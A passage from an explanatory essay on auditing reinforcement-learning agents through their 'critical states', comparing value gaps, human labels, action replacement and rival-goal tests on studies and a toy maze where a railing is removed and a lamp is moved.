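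HIGHLIGHTS was one of four tools available to the model that wrote the explanations. Kim and colleagues regard it as useful but potentially noisy evidence. Their method, FAX, therefore breaks a draft explanation into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the policy. For example, to test the claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron, FAX can remove the iron from the game and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe.

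FAX scored 0.46. It scored 0.17 without the tests, and 0.18 when the model reflected on its draft instead of testing it. The strongest alternative, a dashboard that displayed the tools' output, scored 0.20. The untested explanations were as fluent and relevant as the tested ones, so a reader would have had little warning that most of the predictions drawn from them were wrong.

The comparison favours FAX somewhat, because FAX checks its claims by editing the game and running the policy, which is also how the benchmark scores them. An explanation can also score higher by making simpler claims, since the predictions depend on what it says. Even with testing, more than half of the predictions failed, and nobody has checked whether the explanations help people. The experiment shows that checking explanations against the policy is worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether critical states improved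 the explanations, because it didn't compare versions with and without HIGHLIGHTS.

### Finding faults

Researchers could directly test whether people can find faults by planting a known fault in a policy and counting how many people discover it. Greydanus and colleagues ran a similar test with saliency maps. They showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of which had learned to rely on hints planted at the top of the screen. From the videos alone, 68% thought this agent was mainly watching the ball. After seeing the same videos with saliency maps, 68% said it was watching the hints.

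A fault that appears only in rare situations would be harder to find this way, and critical states ought to help in choosing which situations to show. Huber and colleagues describe earlier research in which summaries chosen by various measures of interest helped people identify where an agent needed more training. That task is closer to an auditor's job than picking the better agent, but someone who knows where an agent is undertrained may still not know what it will do wrong.

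In the driving study, two of policy B's ten critical states were situations in which no particular action was needed, whereas policy A's all looked reasonable. The states on a policy's list can therefore reveal a misunderstanding. Huang and colleagues leave open whether people should trust a policy that performs well but has strange critical states. They suspect people shouldn't, because such a policy will probably fail in situations unlike those in its training.

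### What a policy leaves off its own list

The main objection to this kind of audit is that the list can leave out important states. Value gaps and entropy usually come from the policy's own networks, so they reflect those networks' estimates of which states matter. If the estimate for a state is wrong, that state may get a low score, and the auditor will never see it. The first Pong study suggests that people often won't notice the omission.

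*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that an agent's values are only approximations and are hard to compare between agents. Huber and colleagues ran into this problem with Pac-Man agents that had nine possible actions, some of them nearly interchangeable. Two of the three agents had become strongly biased against certain actions. The values of those actions were based on little experience and could be arbitrarily low, so the gap in value between the best and worst actions was no longer informative. Huber and colleagues instead used the gap between the best and second-best actions, which avoids the worst of these errors but still relies on the agent's own estimates.

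Two faults in the example maze show what different remedies can do. In the first, a railing protected the ledge at B throughout training, so both actions led safely to C. The agent learned that the choice didn't matter, and it still picks each action half the time after someone removes the railing. In the second, the agent has learned to follow the lamp at C, and someone hangs the lamp over the wrong exit.

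| What the auditor uses | Railing removed at B | Lamp moved at C |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own value gap | 0, so B is missing from the list | 1, so C is on the list |
| States labelled by a person | B is on the list | C is on the list |
| Values from other agents with the same training | B is probably missing | C is on the list, but the wrong turn looks right |
| Replacing the agent's action with a random one | No change, because the agent already acts at random | Success at C rises from 1% to 50% |
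| Trying each action separately | True gap of 1 | True gap of 1 |
| Comparing the lamp and the signal as rival goals | No disagreement | The goals recommend different turns |

A search for low entropy would also miss B, while a search for high entropy would find B but give the same score to the harmless doors at A.

**Human labels** do well in both cases, and they worked better than the value gap in Du and Driggs-Campbell's highway tests. An auditor could also write down the critical situations before seeing the policy's list, then have a program compare the two. The program would list any omissions, which people seem bad at noticing themselves.

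The weakness is that people label only the dangers they know about. Someone who has seen the maze only with its railing has no reason to think about B. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach puts a heavy burden on the user, who must understand the task and guess how the policy would act in situations that aren't on the list.

**Other models** help only if they contain information the policy lacks. Agents that all trained with the railing will probably all rate the ledge as harmless. An explicit model of the environment, like the one Pranger and colleagues used to prove where a policy is safe, would reveal the danger at the ledge without using the agent's values. But someone has to specify in the model that the railing is missing and write the rule about falling.

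**Action replacement** measures the actual outcomes of actions, so it doesn't rely on the policy's mistaken estimates. But the maze shows that the result depends on how the action is replaced. Replacing the agent's choice at B with a random action reveals nothing, because the agent was already choosing at random, but trying each action in turn shows that one of them is fatal. At C, a random turn does far better than the agent's own, so a method like RICE would mark the agent's wrong turn as unimportant.

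Replacement also can't reveal a fault that the test environment doesn't expose. While the railing is in place and the lamp hangs over the correct exit, every test will correctly show that the agent is doing well, so an auditor needs some other reason to change the maze.

Listing rival goals that the agent might be pursuing can help an auditor decide what to change in a test. An auditor who wonders whether the agent is following the lamp will know to move it, even if the agent's values and entropy look normal. The method can't find the ledge, because an agent has to cross it to reach either exit. It also requires someone to think of the lamp, although searching for levels with high regret can sometimes find a bad outcome without a list of goals.

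Auditors can ask a person or use a list of rival goals to find situations that the policy's own scores would miss, then try the actions there to see whether the danger is real. The policy's own list of critical states is still worth reading, mainly to find wrong actions and states that have no obvious reason to be there. A state's absence from that list is not evidence that the policy is safe there.
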